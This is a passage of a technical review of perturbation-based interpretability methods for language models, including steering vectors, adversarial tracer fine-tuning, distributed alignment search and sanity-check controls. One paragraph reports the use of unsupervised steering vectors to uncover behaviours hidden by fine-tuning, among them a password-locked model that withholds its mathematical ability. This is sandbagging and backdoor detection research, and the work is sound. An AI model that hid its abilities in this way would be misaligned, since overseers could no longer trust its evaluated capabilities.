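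Khorasani and colleagues tested HDMI on Pythia-70M and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, using the measures from Canby and colleagues. They report that HDMI had higher reliability than earlier methods on the same collection of agreement sentences and on CausalGym, a benchmark of linguistic tasks.

Experiments with a probe change a property and test whether the behaviour follows, whereas HDMI changes the behaviour by design and leaves open whether the property changes too. In the two-number example, HDMI moves only the first number, say from (−1, −1) to (1, −1). The model now chooses "are", but the probe's score is −2, so it still classifies the state as singular. At the final layer, the direction is the same for every sentence and depends only on the two chosen words. Such a perturbation is convenient for controlling the output, but to count as evidence about grammatical number, it should also change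 verbs that the researchers did not use to compute it.

### Vectors learned without labels

All these interventions start from a property that the researcher has chosen. Mack and Turner (2024), in *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models*, let the optimiser find directions with a large effect and interpreted them afterwards. They add one vector θ to the hidden state of every token at an early layer and train it to maximise the change at a later layer. In one version, the optimiser maximises

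Σ ‖Z_t(θ) − Z_t(0)‖₂², subject to ‖θ‖₂ = R

where Z_t is the later hidden state of token t. Unlike learned noise, this method fixes the size of the change and looks for the greatest effect. It needs no labels, no target answer and as little as one prompt.

A vector trained on a single arithmetic prompt made the small model Qwen-1.8B-Base work through problems step by step and raised its accuracy on other problems of the same kind from 11% to 63%. The training objective doesn't reward correct answers, and one prompt could hardly have taught the model arithmetic, so the model probably already had most of this ability. A small weight change, learned from the same prompt, produced mathematical reasoning in Portuguese. The method also found behaviours deliberately hidden in the model through fine-tuning, which is a useful test because the right answer was known.

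The length R matters a great deal. For a very small θ, the best direction is the leading eigenvector of the objective's matrix of second derivatives, as in VAT-Text. Mack tried the first few eigenvectors on one prompt and found nothing interesting at any length, so the useful directions apparently depend on how the network responds to larger changes. Adding random vectors of the same length as the useful ones mostly changed only the wording of the model's answer. This control shows that the learned directions are unusual, but it doesn't show that the model uses them when it processes ordinary text.

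*ARENA4.0 Capstone*, a week-long replication of the method, trained 128 vectors on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and found several with a recognisable meaning. Mack later applied a new training algorithm to a version of DeepSeek-Math-7B that shows its full mathematical ability only when the prompt contains a password, and found a vector that recovered much of this ability without the password. *Unsupervised Concept Vector Extraction for Bias Control in LLMs* (Cyberey, Ji and Evans, 2025) also extracts vectors without labelled data, but for a concept chosen in advance, gender. Choosing the concept first makes a vector easier to name but gives up the chance of finding something unexpected.

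Naming a vector after the behaviour it produces can be misleading. *I found >800 orthogonal “write code” steering vectors*, which builds on the method, starts from one vector that makes a model write code and searches for others with much the same effect. It found more than 800, all at right angles to one another. The squared cosines between any single direction and these vectors add up to at most one, so with 800 vectors the typical cosine is no more than about 0.035. If a single direction were responsible for the behaviour, a typical vector would therefore have almost no component along it. Either a tiny component is enough, or the later layers turn many different changes into the same behaviour. Either way, a learned vector shows one way to make the model write code, and there is no reason to treat it as the model's own representation of writing code.

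## Training on one adversarial example and measuring what else changes

In *Perturbation*, Rozner and Shain (2026) change a language model's weights, whereas the probes described so far mostly change an embedding, an attention weight or a hidden state. They fine-tune the model on one sentence containing a wrong word and measure how far the error spreads to other sentences. They assume that if a model uses the same representation for two sentences, damage to that representation will affect both.

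The researchers call the method an adversarial tracer, comparing the wrong word to a substance that doctors inject to see where it travels. The term "adversarial" fits only loosely, because they choose the wrong word instead of using an optimiser to search for the most damaging one. They also call the weight change a "perturbation", although they add nothing to the model's input.

### The loss and the transfer score

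In their main example, the sentence is "A duck quacks" and the wrong word is "glam". A masked language model receives "A … quacks" and gives every word a probability of filling the gap. Fine-tuning minimises

L = log p(duck) − log p(glam)

which makes "duck" less likely in this sentence and "glam" more likely. It takes between one and five steps, and every weight in the model may change. Rozner and Shain then test the model on another sentence. If p is the probability before fine-tuning and p̃ the probability after it, the transfer score is

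R = log [p̃(glam)/p̃(duck)] − log [p(glam)/p(duck)]

Suppose that in "The … led her ducklings", the probability of "duck" falls from 0.2 to 0.15 and that of "glam" rises from 0.0001 to 0.0006. The odds of "glam" against "duck" rise from 0.0005 to 0.004, a factor of eight, so the score is log 8, or 2.08. In "She roasted the …", suppose "duck" stays at 0.1 and "glam" rises from 0.0001 to 0.00012. The score is 0.18, so the change has spread mainly to the sentence about the animal. The model would still almost never write "glam" in either sentence, so a high score can reflect a shift in relative probabilities that is too small to change the model's output.

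For a small weight change, the score has a simple interpretation. Let m be the log odds of the wrong word against the right one. The loss is −m for the training sentence, and the transfer score is the rise in m for the test sentence. After one step of ordinary gradient descent with learning rate η,

R ≈ η ∇m_train·∇m_test

where ∇ is the gradient with respect to the weights. Transfer is high when the two sentences depend on the same weights in the same way.

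Rozner and Shain used a version of Adam, an optimiser that adjusts the step size for each weight. Its first step moves every weight by about the learning rate, η, in the direction that lowers the loss. This is the sign formula of Goodfellow and colleagues applied to weights, with η as the size limit. For RoBERTa-large in the first study, training took five steps with an η of 0.00001, so no weight moved by much more than 0.00005.

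### Two uses of "-er"

The suffix "-er" turns verbs into nouns ("teach", "teacher") and adjectives into comparatives ("tall", "taller"). Rozner and Shain collected 98 sentences, each containing a different noun or comparative formed this way. For each sentence, they fine-tuned a model on that sentence alone to prefer the word without its suffix, as in "The man was tall than the boy", and measured how much this preference transferred to the other sentences.

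They summarised the scores as "clusterability", roughly the probability that two sentences from the same class have a higher transfer score than two from different classes. Chance is 0.5 and perfect separation is 1. The table also covers the second study, on word senses. The cosine columns use the cosine similarity between the target word's hidden states in the two sentences, at whichever layer separated the classes best.

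| Model | "-er", trained | "-er", untrained | "-er", best cosine | Senses, trained | Senses, untrained | Senses, best cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT-base | 0.837 | 0.529 | 0.912 | 0.829 | 0.556 | 0.755 |
| ModernBERT-large | 0.857 | 0.537 | 0.883 | 0.871 | 0.553 | 0.801 |
| RoBERTa-base | 0.867 | 0.514 | 0.868 | 0.811 | 0.502 | 0.798 |
| RoBERTa-large | 0.889 | 0.518 | 0.893 | 0.845 | 0.515 | 0.889 |
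| GPT-BERT | 0.737 | 0.537 | 0.908 | 0.692 | 0.563 | 0.713 |

In the trained RoBERTa-large, the average transfer score was 1.73 within a class and 0.003 between classes. Fine-tuning on one comparative therefore multiplied the odds of the wrong form by more than five for other comparatives but barely changed them for nouns such as "teacher".

The untrained model also showed transfer, but only between words that share a token, such as the piece "er" at the end of two words that RoBERTa splits. Pairs that share a token had an average score of 2.6 within a class and 3.3 between classes, while pairs with no shared token scored close to zero. The gradient formula explains this, because each token has its own output vector, so lowering the score of "er" in one word lowers it in every other word that contains it. Clusterability is therefore near chance in untrained models because this transfer does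 not depend on the two classes.

Cosine similarity at the best layer did better than fine-tuning in every model, though only by 0.001 in RoBERTa-base. The comparison favored cosine similarity because Rozner and Shain chose the layer using the test scores and let the model see the target word, which they masked for fine-tuning. At the last layer, cosine similarity did worse than fine-tuning in all five models.

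Tokenisation accounts for the gap. On single-token words, fine-tuning reached 0.981 in RoBERTa-large, compared with 0.944 for the best cosine layer, and it scored higher in four of the five models. On words of several tokens, it reached only 0.796, compared with 0.917 for the best cosine layer. Rozner and Shain suspect that the problem comes from replacing a word of several tokens, such as "merrier", with a single token, "merry", because the two versions of the sentence no longer line up.

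They call the method unsupervised because each run uses one unlabelled sentence. However, they chose the learning rate and number of steps to maximise clusterability on a separate set of labelled sentences. This probably barely inflated the results, because RoBERTa-large scored almost the same on those sentences (0.898) as on the test sentences, and many other settings also worked well.

It is less clear what the two clusters represent. When Rozner and Shain fine-tuned on the word alone, clusterability for single-token words rose to 0.995, so the model can separate the classes without sentence context. But "teacher" is a noun and "taller" is an adjective, so a model that encoded only parts of speech could produce the same clusters. Testing the transfer from "taller" to irregular comparatives such as "worse" would show whether the suffix matters.

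### Word senses

The second study used CoarseWSD-20, a collection of Wikipedia sentences that each contain one of 20 ambiguous nouns, labelled by sense. Rozner and Shain took up to 100 sentences per noun and always replaced the noun with "glam". Three other replacements gave similar results in ModernBERT-large, with clusterability between 0.865 and 0.889.

Here fine-tuning beat the best cosine layer in three of the five models. The scores also varied sensibly between senses. For "square", the geometric shape and the town square transferred more to each other than either did to the company. For "chair", the dataset had mislabelled three sentences that seemed to fall in the wrong cluster.

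Rozner and Shain argue that cosine similarity only describes hidden states, while their own scores show a causal effect on learning. In this study, the two measures overlap more than that contrast suggests. The log odds of "glam" against "duck" are (w_glam − w_duck)·h plus a constant, where h is the last vector before the output layer and the two w's are the words' output vectors. The gradient with respect to w_glam is h, and with respect to w_duck it is −h. In one ordinary gradient step, the output vectors therefore contribute

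2η h_train·h_test

to the transfer score. This is a dot product of two vectors from the unmodified model, much like an unnormalised cosine similarity. The rest of the score comes from changes to earlier layers, and freezing the output vectors would show how large that part is. The problem doesn't arise for single-token words in the "-er" study, because each sentence there uses a different pair of words.

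### Sentences with a displaced word

In "I know who the man liked", "who" is the object of "liked" but comes before it. Linguists call "who" the filler and the empty position after "liked" the gap. A full stop can follow "liked" here, but "him" can't. Without a filler, as in "I know that the man liked", the next word can be "him" but not a full stop. Linguists disagree about how much the various filler-gap constructions have in common, so this study, unlike the first two, addresses an open question.

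The sentences come from a dataset by Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald (2025) with seven constructions, including questions, relative clauses and sentences such as "Who the man liked was …". Rozner and Shain fine-tuned Pythia 1.4B, a model that predicts the next token, to continue a filler-gap sentence wrongly, for example with "him" after "I know who the man liked". They measured how much more likely wrong continuations became in other filler-gap sentences. The test words always differed from the training words, so transfer could not come from a shared output vector.

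Rozner and Shain also measured transfer to a matched control, the same test sentence without its filler, and subtracted it. If fine-tuning had only taught the model to prefer pronouns to full stops, both versions would change equally and the difference would be zero. In the fully trained model the difference averaged 0.90, which means that the factor by which fine-tuning raised the odds of the wrong continuation was about 2.5 times as large when the test sentence had a filler. The matched control gives a fairer comparison than their two other controls, which involve verb agreement and verbs without an object, because they used those two to tune their settings and did not use the matched control.

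Some similarities in wording remain after subtracting the control. Five of the seven constructions use "who" as the filler when the filler is a person, and the matched controls lack that word. Some of the transfer could therefore be due to the word "who". The strongest transfer between different constructions was always between two that contain "who", and the weakest involved sentences without it, such as "Actually, the boy the man liked".

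However, the word can't explain the whole effect. When the filler referred to a person in one sentence and a thing in the other (typically "what"), the difference from the control was still 0.77, compared with 1.36 when both fillers referred to people. The difference was 0.69 when only one of the sentences had its gap inside a further clause, as in "I know who the nurse said that the man liked". Boguraev and colleagues had found little transfer between sentences that differed in this second way.

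The weight change did little general damage. The model's perplexity on 10,000 words of Wikipedia text rose from 23.58 to 23.60. This average could hide large changes in a few unusual sentences, but it rules out a broken model as the cause of the scores.

### How the distinction emerges during training

Rozner and Shain repeated the study on 13 published checkpoints from Pythia's training. At step 0 there was almost no transfer. By step 512, fine-tuning on a filler-gap sentence strongly affected other sentences, but it affected those with and without a filler equally. Transfer at this stage was strongest between constructions whose continuations come from the same list of words, such as relative clauses and "Who the man liked was …", which both continue with a verb.

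By about step 2,000, the filler-gap sentences had begun to show more transfer than their matched controls, and the difference was much larger at the end of training (step 143,000). Transfer to the control with objectless verbs, such as "Once some man ran", peaked around step 512 and had mostly disappeared by step 5,000.

These curves are easier to interpret than the information curves for BERT and the LSTM discussed earlier, because every checkpoint has a matched control. Training can make a model more sensitive to any weight change, which would raise both curves but would not by itself separate two curves that had been level. The result still comes from a single training run of one model.

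Arora, Jurafsky and Potts (2024), in *CausalGym*, found a similar point in training with a different method. They studied a related filler-gap task in Pythia 1B, which was trained on the same data in the same order. By step 2,000, changing the hidden state at a few positions, including the filler, affected the model's next word. Changing it at the main verb mattered only after step 10,000. They concluded that the model learns the task in distinct stages.

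### Distributed alignment search

Arora and colleagues used distributed alignment search (DAS), which Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*. Like the probe-guided interventions of the previous section, DAS changes a hidden state, but it takes the new values from another input. The researcher first proposes an algorithm that the model might use, such as "find the subject's number, then choose the verb". DAS then looks for the part of the hidden state that holds the intermediate result:

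1. Run the model on a base input ("The author near the senators") and a source input ("The authors near the senators").
2. Rotate both hidden states with the same matrix.
3. Replace chosen coordinates of the base with those of the source.
4. Rotate back, run the remaining layers and check whether the output is what the algorithm predicts, here "are".

Gradient descent adjusts the rotation until the predicted output becomes likely, while the model's weights stay fixed. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps that give the predicted output.

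Geiger and colleagues use a tiny network to explain why a rotation is needed. The network answers "true" only if both its inputs are 1. Its two hidden units hold the inputs rotated by 20 degrees, and it answers "true" if their sum exceeds 1.8. For the input (0, 1) the units are −0.34 and 0.94, and for (1, 1) they are 0.60 and 1.28. Changing the first input of (0, 1) to 1 should give "true". But copying the first hidden unit from (1, 1) into (0, 1) gives a sum of 1.54, which is "false", because each unit mixes both inputs. Undoing the rotation recovers the separate inputs, so copying the first one gives (1, 1) and the answer "true".

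Rozner and Shain object that DAS trains for the effect it is supposed to detect, so it may create the structure the researcher proposed. Arora and colleagues had tested this with control tasks, in which the model had to produce "dog" in place of "he" and "give" in place of "she". These replacement words are unrelated to gender, so any effect shows what the method can force a model to do. *CausalGym* defines selectivity as the effect on the real task minus the effect on the control.

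In Pythia 1B, DAS had an average effect of 10.74, compared with 3.66 for an ordinary linear probe used to steer the model. But the probe was more selective, both in this model (4.24 against 3.34) and in every other model with at least 160 million parameters. DAS also had an effect in newly initialised models. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), which introduced a variant of DAS that also learns how many coordinates to swap, had already reported this effect.

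Rozner and Shain add that DAS is less selective than even the difference in means, which subtracts the average hidden state of one class from that of the other. The averages in the main text of *CausalGym* support this only for the three largest models.

The objection about controls applies to the filler-gap study. DAS takes its source and base from the two halves of a matched pair, so it needs "I know that the man liked" for training. Single-example fine-tuning trains only on the version with "who", so the version with "that" can serve as a control. It also takes much less compute. One checkpoint took 15 minutes on one GPU, while Boguraev and colleagues reported 262 hours on two GPUs for DAS.

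### When any network fits any algorithm

A rotation can find only information that the hidden state encodes linearly, and some representations appear not to be linear. More flexible maps could find nonlinear information too, but Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that without any limit on the map, the method can match every network to every algorithm for the task.

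The proof assumes that the possible inputs are countable, that different inputs always give different hidden states, and that each layer has, for every output, some hidden state that produces it. It also assumes that the network solves the task and has enough units in the right order to match the algorithm's steps. Roughly, a sufficiently flexible map can then identify the input from its hidden state, as in a lookup table, compute the algorithm's answer, and choose a hidden state that makes the network give that answer. Because the map computes the answer itself, a perfect match gives no information about the network.

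Sutter and colleagues showed that such maps can be learned in practice. Their task was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is "Juana". The proposed algorithm first determines the order of the names, then picks one. With a flexible map, interchange intervention accuracy was perfect in randomly initialised Pythia models of every size they tried. With rotations, interchange intervention accuracy in the 410-million-parameter model followed the model's progress on the task much more closely, although it was sometimes higher than the model's task accuracy.

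A linear map may miss real structure, and a flexible one can invent it. Rozner and Shain want to avoid this dilemma. Their method has no map to fit, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. How serious the problem remains for DAS depends on how well researchers can detect an invented match. The flexible maps failed when Sutter and colleagues tested them on names that hadn't appeared in training, which suggests that the maps had memorised the training names.

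### The defence of alignment search

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who use DAS, make a similar point in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They insist that researchers must train DAS on many examples and test it on different ones. Makelov, Lange and Nanda had argued that DAS can succeed through a path the model never normally uses.

The dispute centres on a network that copies its input x. Its three hidden units hold x, 0 and x, and its output is twice the second unit plus the third. If the base input is 1 and the source input is 5, swapping along a direction that mixes the first two units equally changes the hidden state from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 5, as if the swap had found the right variable. But the information came from the first unit, which has no effect on the output, and passed through the second, which is always zero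 without the swap.

To detect such cases, Makelov and colleagues remove the part of the direction that doesn't affect the output and check how much of the effect remains. Wu and colleagues showed that the third unit also fails this test, even though both groups accept it as the right answer. Only 20% of its effect remains, and the output is 1.8 instead of 5. The test is therefore unreliable, but this doesn't make the mixed direction a good explanation, since no input produces the state (3, 2, 1).

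Wu and colleagues also questioned the evidence from real models. In GPT-2, the supposedly illusory directions changed the model's answer as predicted in at most 4.2% of cases, which Wu and colleagues regard as a failure to find anything. They reached 70% at another location in the network. In a second experiment, Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts, so it could simply learn to return the second answer.

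Requiring tests on new examples is reasonable and would have exposed the flexible maps of Sutter and colleagues, but it isn't enough. Arora and colleagues kept their training and test pairs separate and still found effects on arbitrary words and in untrained models, possibly because their pairs came from templates that reuse the same words in each position. DAS results are more convincing when the test pairs use new vocabulary and the results are compared with those from a control task and an untrained model. The rotation should stay linear unless there is a specific reason to relax that constraint.

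### What transfer does not reveal

If two sentences share a representation in a model, damaging that representation by fine-tuning on one sentence should also affect the other. Such an effect doesn't prove that they share a representation, because two sentences can also depend on the same weights when they have similar words, contexts or grammatical categories. There is no formal rule for choosing the comparison sentences, and Rozner and Shain acknowledge that the conclusions are only as good as this choice.

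All three studies used English, and the largest model had 1.4 billion parameters. The first two used masked models because the words that clarify an ambiguous word often come after it. In "A duck quacks", a left-to-right model has to predict "duck" before it processes "quacks", so the method can't yet reliably test word senses in most current language models.

A high transfer score also doesn't show which layer distinguishes the animal from the food, or how to change that distinction, because fine-tuning may change every weight. DAS, despite its problems, tests a particular layer and position. Rozner and Shain suggest letting only some layers or modules change during fine-tuning. If the separation between senses remained when only one layer could change, that layer would be a candidate for closer study, although it might just be a convenient place to learn the new word.

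## Tests of whether a perturbation shows what a model encodes

Suppose a small change to a hidden state makes a model write "are" instead of "is". A researcher might draw any of four conclusions, each of which needs different evidence: that the output is sensitive to the change, that the layer retains the subject's grammatical number, that the model uses this information, or that the model has a concept of plurality.

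### Four claims

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The output is sensitive to a change | The output changes more than it does under random changes of the same size |
| A layer retains some information | A probe recovers the information from new hidden states, and does so better than from those of an untrained model |
| The model uses the information | Changing this information and nothing else alters the output in the way the researcher predicted |
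| The model represents a concept people would recognise | The change has the same effect wherever the concept occurs, including in words the researcher didn't use to find it, and little effect elsewhere |

Researchers often use evidence for one claim to support a different one. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives an example in which a probe reads a concept from a hidden state and researchers report this as evidence that the network computes the concept. A network can retain information that plays no part in its decision, as the invertible network described in the first section did.

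The last claim is the hardest to support. If a direction in the hidden state turns "is" into "are" after "dogs" and "films", it might represent plurality or nouns that end in "s". Testing the direction on "children" and "bus" would help distinguish these possibilities.

### When either word is enough

Even a test of sensitivity can miss a word the model uses. Suppose a classifier answers "yes" if either of two words is positive. It gives each word a value of 1 if the word is positive and 0 if it isn't, and computes

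h = min(1, a + b)

where a and b are the two values and the answer is "yes" when h is 1. In "funny and touching", both values are 1. Replacing "funny" with a neutral word leaves h at 1, and so does replacing "touching". Only replacing both lowers it to 0. Someone who changed one word at a time would conclude that neither matters, although the classifier uses nothing else.

The gradient is zero for both words too, because h doesn't change until the sum falls below 1. A search with an L2 limit of 0.7 would also find nothing, since the smallest change that brings the sum down to 1 has length 0.71. Learned noise does somewhat better because it moves both words at once. It changes h once it is wide enough, whereas noise on a word the classifier ignored would never change h.

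The dependence shows up in other texts, such as "funny and long", where replacing "funny" does change the answer. If each word is positive half the time, independently of the other, h carries 0.81 bits about the pair and 0.31 bits about each word. Testing the words together also reveals the dependence, because the interaction formula from the section on relations between words gives 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1. But a text of 20 words has more than a million subsets, so testing them all is impractical.

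The same problem occurs inside a network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes a network in which two hidden units copy the same input, 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. Setting one unit to 0 never changes the output, so an explanation that mentions only the first unit and one that mentions only the second both fit perfectly. They are equally simple, so preferring the simpler explanation doesn't help.

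Switching a unit on is more informative than deleting one. If the input is 0 and the researcher sets the first unit to 1, the output becomes 1, which an explanation that mentions only the second unit can't predict. Deleting part of a hidden state is therefore a poor test of whether the model needs it. *Refit the Probe* (2026) makes this point about single directions in its subtitle. But in a large network, researchers don't know in advance which interventions will separate the pathways.

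### Randomised weights

If a method gives much the same explanation for a trained model and a random one, the explanation can't depend on what the model learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, turned this into a test for methods that highlight the important parts of an input. They replaced a model's weights with random ones, all at once, progressively through the layers, or in only one layer at a time, and compared the explanations before and after.

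For a linear model f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the gradient is (w₁, w₂), so changing the weights changes the explanation. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a review, reports that two more elaborate methods for images, guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, give explanations that are largely independent of the model's weights. Adebayo and colleagues also compared models trained on correct labels with models trained on shuffled ones. An explanation that depends on the relation between inputs and labels should differ between the two.

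*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applies the idea to probes. (The title refers to a 2009 study in which a brain scan of a dead salmon appeared to show responses to photographs of people, because the researchers had deliberately left out a statistical correction.) The paper compares a trained model's score with the scores of B randomised models and computes

p = (1 + the number of random models that score at least as well) / (B + 1)

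With 100 random models, the smallest possible p is 0.0099. Even 20 are enough to get below the usual threshold of 0.05.

On 1,000 film reviews, probes on every layer of BERT predicted sentiment much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on 100 randomly initialised copies. A random network still gives different words different vectors, so a probe can probably learn which words occur in positive reviews even without pretraining. For parts of speech, only probes on BERT's middle layers did better than those on the random copies. The other layers may still contain the information, since much of it is available from the words themselves, but their probe scores are no evidence that pretraining added it.

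The choice of what to randomise also matters. Another experiment in the paper kept the embeddings of Pythia-160M and randomised only the layers above them. A linear probe on the embeddings of place names explained about 45% of the variation in the places' coordinates. After the random layers, the figure was still about 38%. The trained layers did better than the random ones, most clearly towards the end of the network, but much of the geographic information was already in the embeddings.

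A similar comparison would be useful for iAdvT-Text. If researchers randomised the LSTM and kept the embeddings, each word would still have the same ten neighbours, so the method would still produce readable perturbations towards related words, even without anything the LSTM had learned. The test would therefore have to compare how the trained and random classifiers rank those neighbours, for example by counting how often each ranks a word of the opposite sentiment first.

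A method can pass a randomisation test and still give the wrong result. The gradient of the either-word classifier depends on its weights, yet it is zero for both words in "funny and touching". The checklist in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) recommends reporting at least one randomisation test, a measure of stability and a measure of faithfulness, such as how much the output changes when the researcher removes the highest-ranked words. This faithfulness measure would also give the wrong result for "funny and touching" if the researcher removed only one word.

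### Control tasks for probes

A randomised model shows how much a probe can read without pretraining. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) instead tests how much the probe can learn by itself. Its control task gives each word in the vocabulary a random label that stays the same in every sentence. For example, "dog" might always count as a verb and "run" always as an adjective. The labels follow no linguistic rule, so a probe has to memorise them word by word. As in *CausalGym*, selectivity is the score on the real task minus the score on the control task, but here the score is the probe's accuracy.

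A probe that scores 95% on parts of speech and 90% on random labels has a selectivity of only 5 points, so its high score is weak evidence that the model encodes grammar. Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes were more selective than small neural networks on parts of speech, at similar accuracy. The neural networks were more accurate on the harder task of predicting grammatical links between words, and redesigning them made them more selective but slightly less accurate.

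*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, treats high selectivity as a sign that the hidden states encode the property, and low selectivity as a reason for doubt. Results in *Probing via Prompting* (2022) call the measure itself into question. The paper's probe, which works by prompting the model, reached 74.48% accuracy on random labels, 19.80 points below its accuracy on real parts of speech. That gap made it the least selective probe in the comparison, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite.

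The contradiction arises because the control label depends only on the word, which hidden states usually reveal. A probe can therefore do well on the control task by reading the hidden state accurately, as a probe should. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) proposes measuring how many bits it takes to transmit the labels to someone who already has the hidden states. The number of bits rises when a probe has to memorise many exceptions, and the paper reports that the result depends less on tuning the probe.

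A control should test for the shortcut a probe is most likely to use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether a hidden state taken from a model's written reasoning would recover the answer when inserted elsewhere. States from early in the reasoning worked more often, so a probe could succeed by detecting only a state's position. One control therefore gave all the states at a position the same random label, and another shuffled the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes did better than the second control, by an average of 0.284 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.

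These controls test only whether a layer retains information, since neither probe changes the model's computation.

### Tasks with a known solution

On ordinary text, nobody knows the right explanation, so researchers also test their methods on artificial tasks, such as the sequence reversal used for learned noise. *Refit the Probe* uses three such tasks: deciding whether a count is odd or even, matching nested brackets, and combining rearrangements of three objects. Each has intermediate values that a correct solution can track. Probes recovered these values almost perfectly in the first two tasks, but in the third, accuracy fell to 93.83% in a Transformer.

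The paper paired each probe with control probes trained on labels from other sequences, using ten shuffles and three training runs of each model. On the odd-or-even task, the control probes' average accuracy stayed within 0.2 percentage points of 50%, the score for guessing. On the other two tasks, it stayed close to the score for guessing from the position in the sequence. The real probes' high scores therefore don't come from memorising arbitrary labels.

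We can know the solution to a task without knowing how a particular network solves it. A network can decide whether a sequence has an odd number of ones by updating its answer after each symbol, or by counting the ones and checking the total at the end. Both methods give the right answer, but only the first needs the intermediate answers. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites exhaustive searches of small networks by Méloux and colleagues (2025), who found many incompatible explanations for the same behaviour, some of them in random networks.

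### Seeds and settings

Many perturbation methods begin from a random point, and all of them have settings such as ε or λ. Repeating the search on the same model with different starting points and settings shows how much the result depends on them. For example, learned noise can rank two words differently at different values of λ. A word pair that appears in only one run out of ten is a poor basis for a conclusion about the model.

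Zafar and colleagues (2021) found that interpretability methods gave different results for text classifiers that differed only in their random initial weights. This could mean that the methods are unreliable or that the classifiers learned different solutions. For example, if the two words were always both positive or both negative in the training set of a classifier like the one above, one retrained copy could rely on the first word and another on the second, so their explanations should differ. To tell these cases apart, researchers can run the search several times on each copy. If the results agree within each copy but differ between copies, the models probably differ.

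Trying many settings also creates false discoveries. Among 200 comparisons of unrelated variables, about ten will pass a 5% threshold by chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* deliberately produces such a result by correlating the sentiment of 300 reviews with many components of a random BERT model's hidden states. Correcting for the number of comparisons removes these errors. Researchers testing perturbations can report all the texts and settings they tried, or choose the settings on one set of texts and count successes on another.

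### Explanations that change with a synonym

Another way to test stability is to make small changes to the text. Sinha, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Perturbing Inputs for Fragile Interpretations in Deep Natural Language Processing*, searched for word swaps that keep the predicted label but change the explanation as much as possible. They started with the words whose removal affected the prediction most, tried up to 50 near-synonyms for each, and kept the swap that moved the explanation's word scores furthest.

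The researchers tested two methods for scoring words. Integrated gradients adds up the gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one. LIME fits a simple model to the classifier's outputs on altered versions of the text. The table shows the correlation between word rankings before and after the swaps, for integrated gradients on SST-2 film reviews. A correlation of 1 means the order didn't change. The "random" columns use swaps that passed the same checks but that the researchers didn't select for their effect on the explanation.

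| Model | Under 10% of words, selected | Under 10%, random | 40–50% of words, selected | 40–50%, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.31 | 0.47 |
| RoBERTa | 0.64 | 0.81 | 0.42 | 0.48 |
| BERT trained on adversarial examples | 0.53 | 0.73 | 0.14 | 0.36 |

Sinha and colleagues emphasise that the correlation falls by over 20% when they change fewer than 10% of the words. Random synonyms account for at least half of this fall, and the search adds another 0.15 to 0.20. The most important words also stayed much the same. With DistilBERT, 77% of the words in the top half stayed there after the selected swaps, compared with 81% after random ones. (For LIME, the printed tables of rank correlations and top-half overlap are identical, so one is probably a copying error.) Training on adversarial examples, which is meant to make predictions more robust, didn't make BERT's explanations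 stable.

A changed explanation can still be correct. Suppose a classifier's score is the larger of two word values, 2.1 for "funny" and 2.0 for "touching". The gradient assigns all the importance to "funny". Replacing "funny" with "amusing", at 1.9, lowers the score by only 0.1 but moves all the importance to "touching". Both explanations correctly describe how the score responds to small changes.

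The model's confidence can also change when the label doesn't. In one example, "a sometimes tedious film" became "a occasionally exasperating flick", and DistilBERT's confidence in the negative label fell from 0.98 to 0.57. An explanation that stayed the same would not have reflected this real change in the model's response. RoBERTa's average confidence stayed at 0.98 after up to four word swaps, so changes in confidence can't account for its unstable explanations.

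### Whether perturbed inputs resemble real ones

The phrase "a occasionally exasperating flick" also shows that swaps with close synonyms can produce odd text. Sinha and colleagues measured perplexity with a small GPT-2 model, and the swaps selected for DistilBERT raised it from 131 to 287 on SST-2, from 76 to 241 on AG News and from 39 to 65 on IMDB. On SST-2, the selected sentences also differed from the originals by about 0.6 grammatical errors on average. A model that behaves strangely on such sentences may still behave sensibly on ordinary ones. Scoring paraphrases written by people would show how much of the instability comes from the awkward wording.

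This check is harder for perturbed embeddings and hidden states because most of these vectors match no text. Researchers can measure how far a perturbed hidden state lies from the nearest one produced by a real sentence, and compare this with the usual distance between hidden states from real sentences. They can also put the named word into the text, as the section on sparse perturbations recommends. Neither check proves that the interpretation is right, but a perturbation that fails both is weak evidence about how the model processes language.

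### Perturbations that a model learns to detect

Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2021), in *Interpreting the Robustness of Neural NLP Models to Textual Perturbations*, connected a model's sensitivity to a perturbation with its ability to detect it. They used fixed changes such as typing errors, shuffled words and letters replaced by digits, without an optimiser. To measure how easily a model learns to detect one of them, they followed three steps:

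1. Give every text in the dataset a random label, 0 or 1, so that nothing in the original text predicts it.
2. Apply the perturbation to a fraction p of the training texts labelled 1.
3. Train the model, then compare its accuracy on test texts labelled 1 with and without the perturbation.

"Learnability" is the model's accuracy on the perturbed texts minus its accuracy on the unperturbed ones. A model that has learned to answer 1 whenever it detects the perturbation and 0 otherwise has 100% accuracy on the perturbed texts and zero on the unperturbed ones, so its learnability is 1. All the models reached a learnability of 1 when p was 1. They differed mainly at small values of p, so Zhang and colleagues averaged learnability over eight values of p from 0.001 to 1 on a logarithmic scale.

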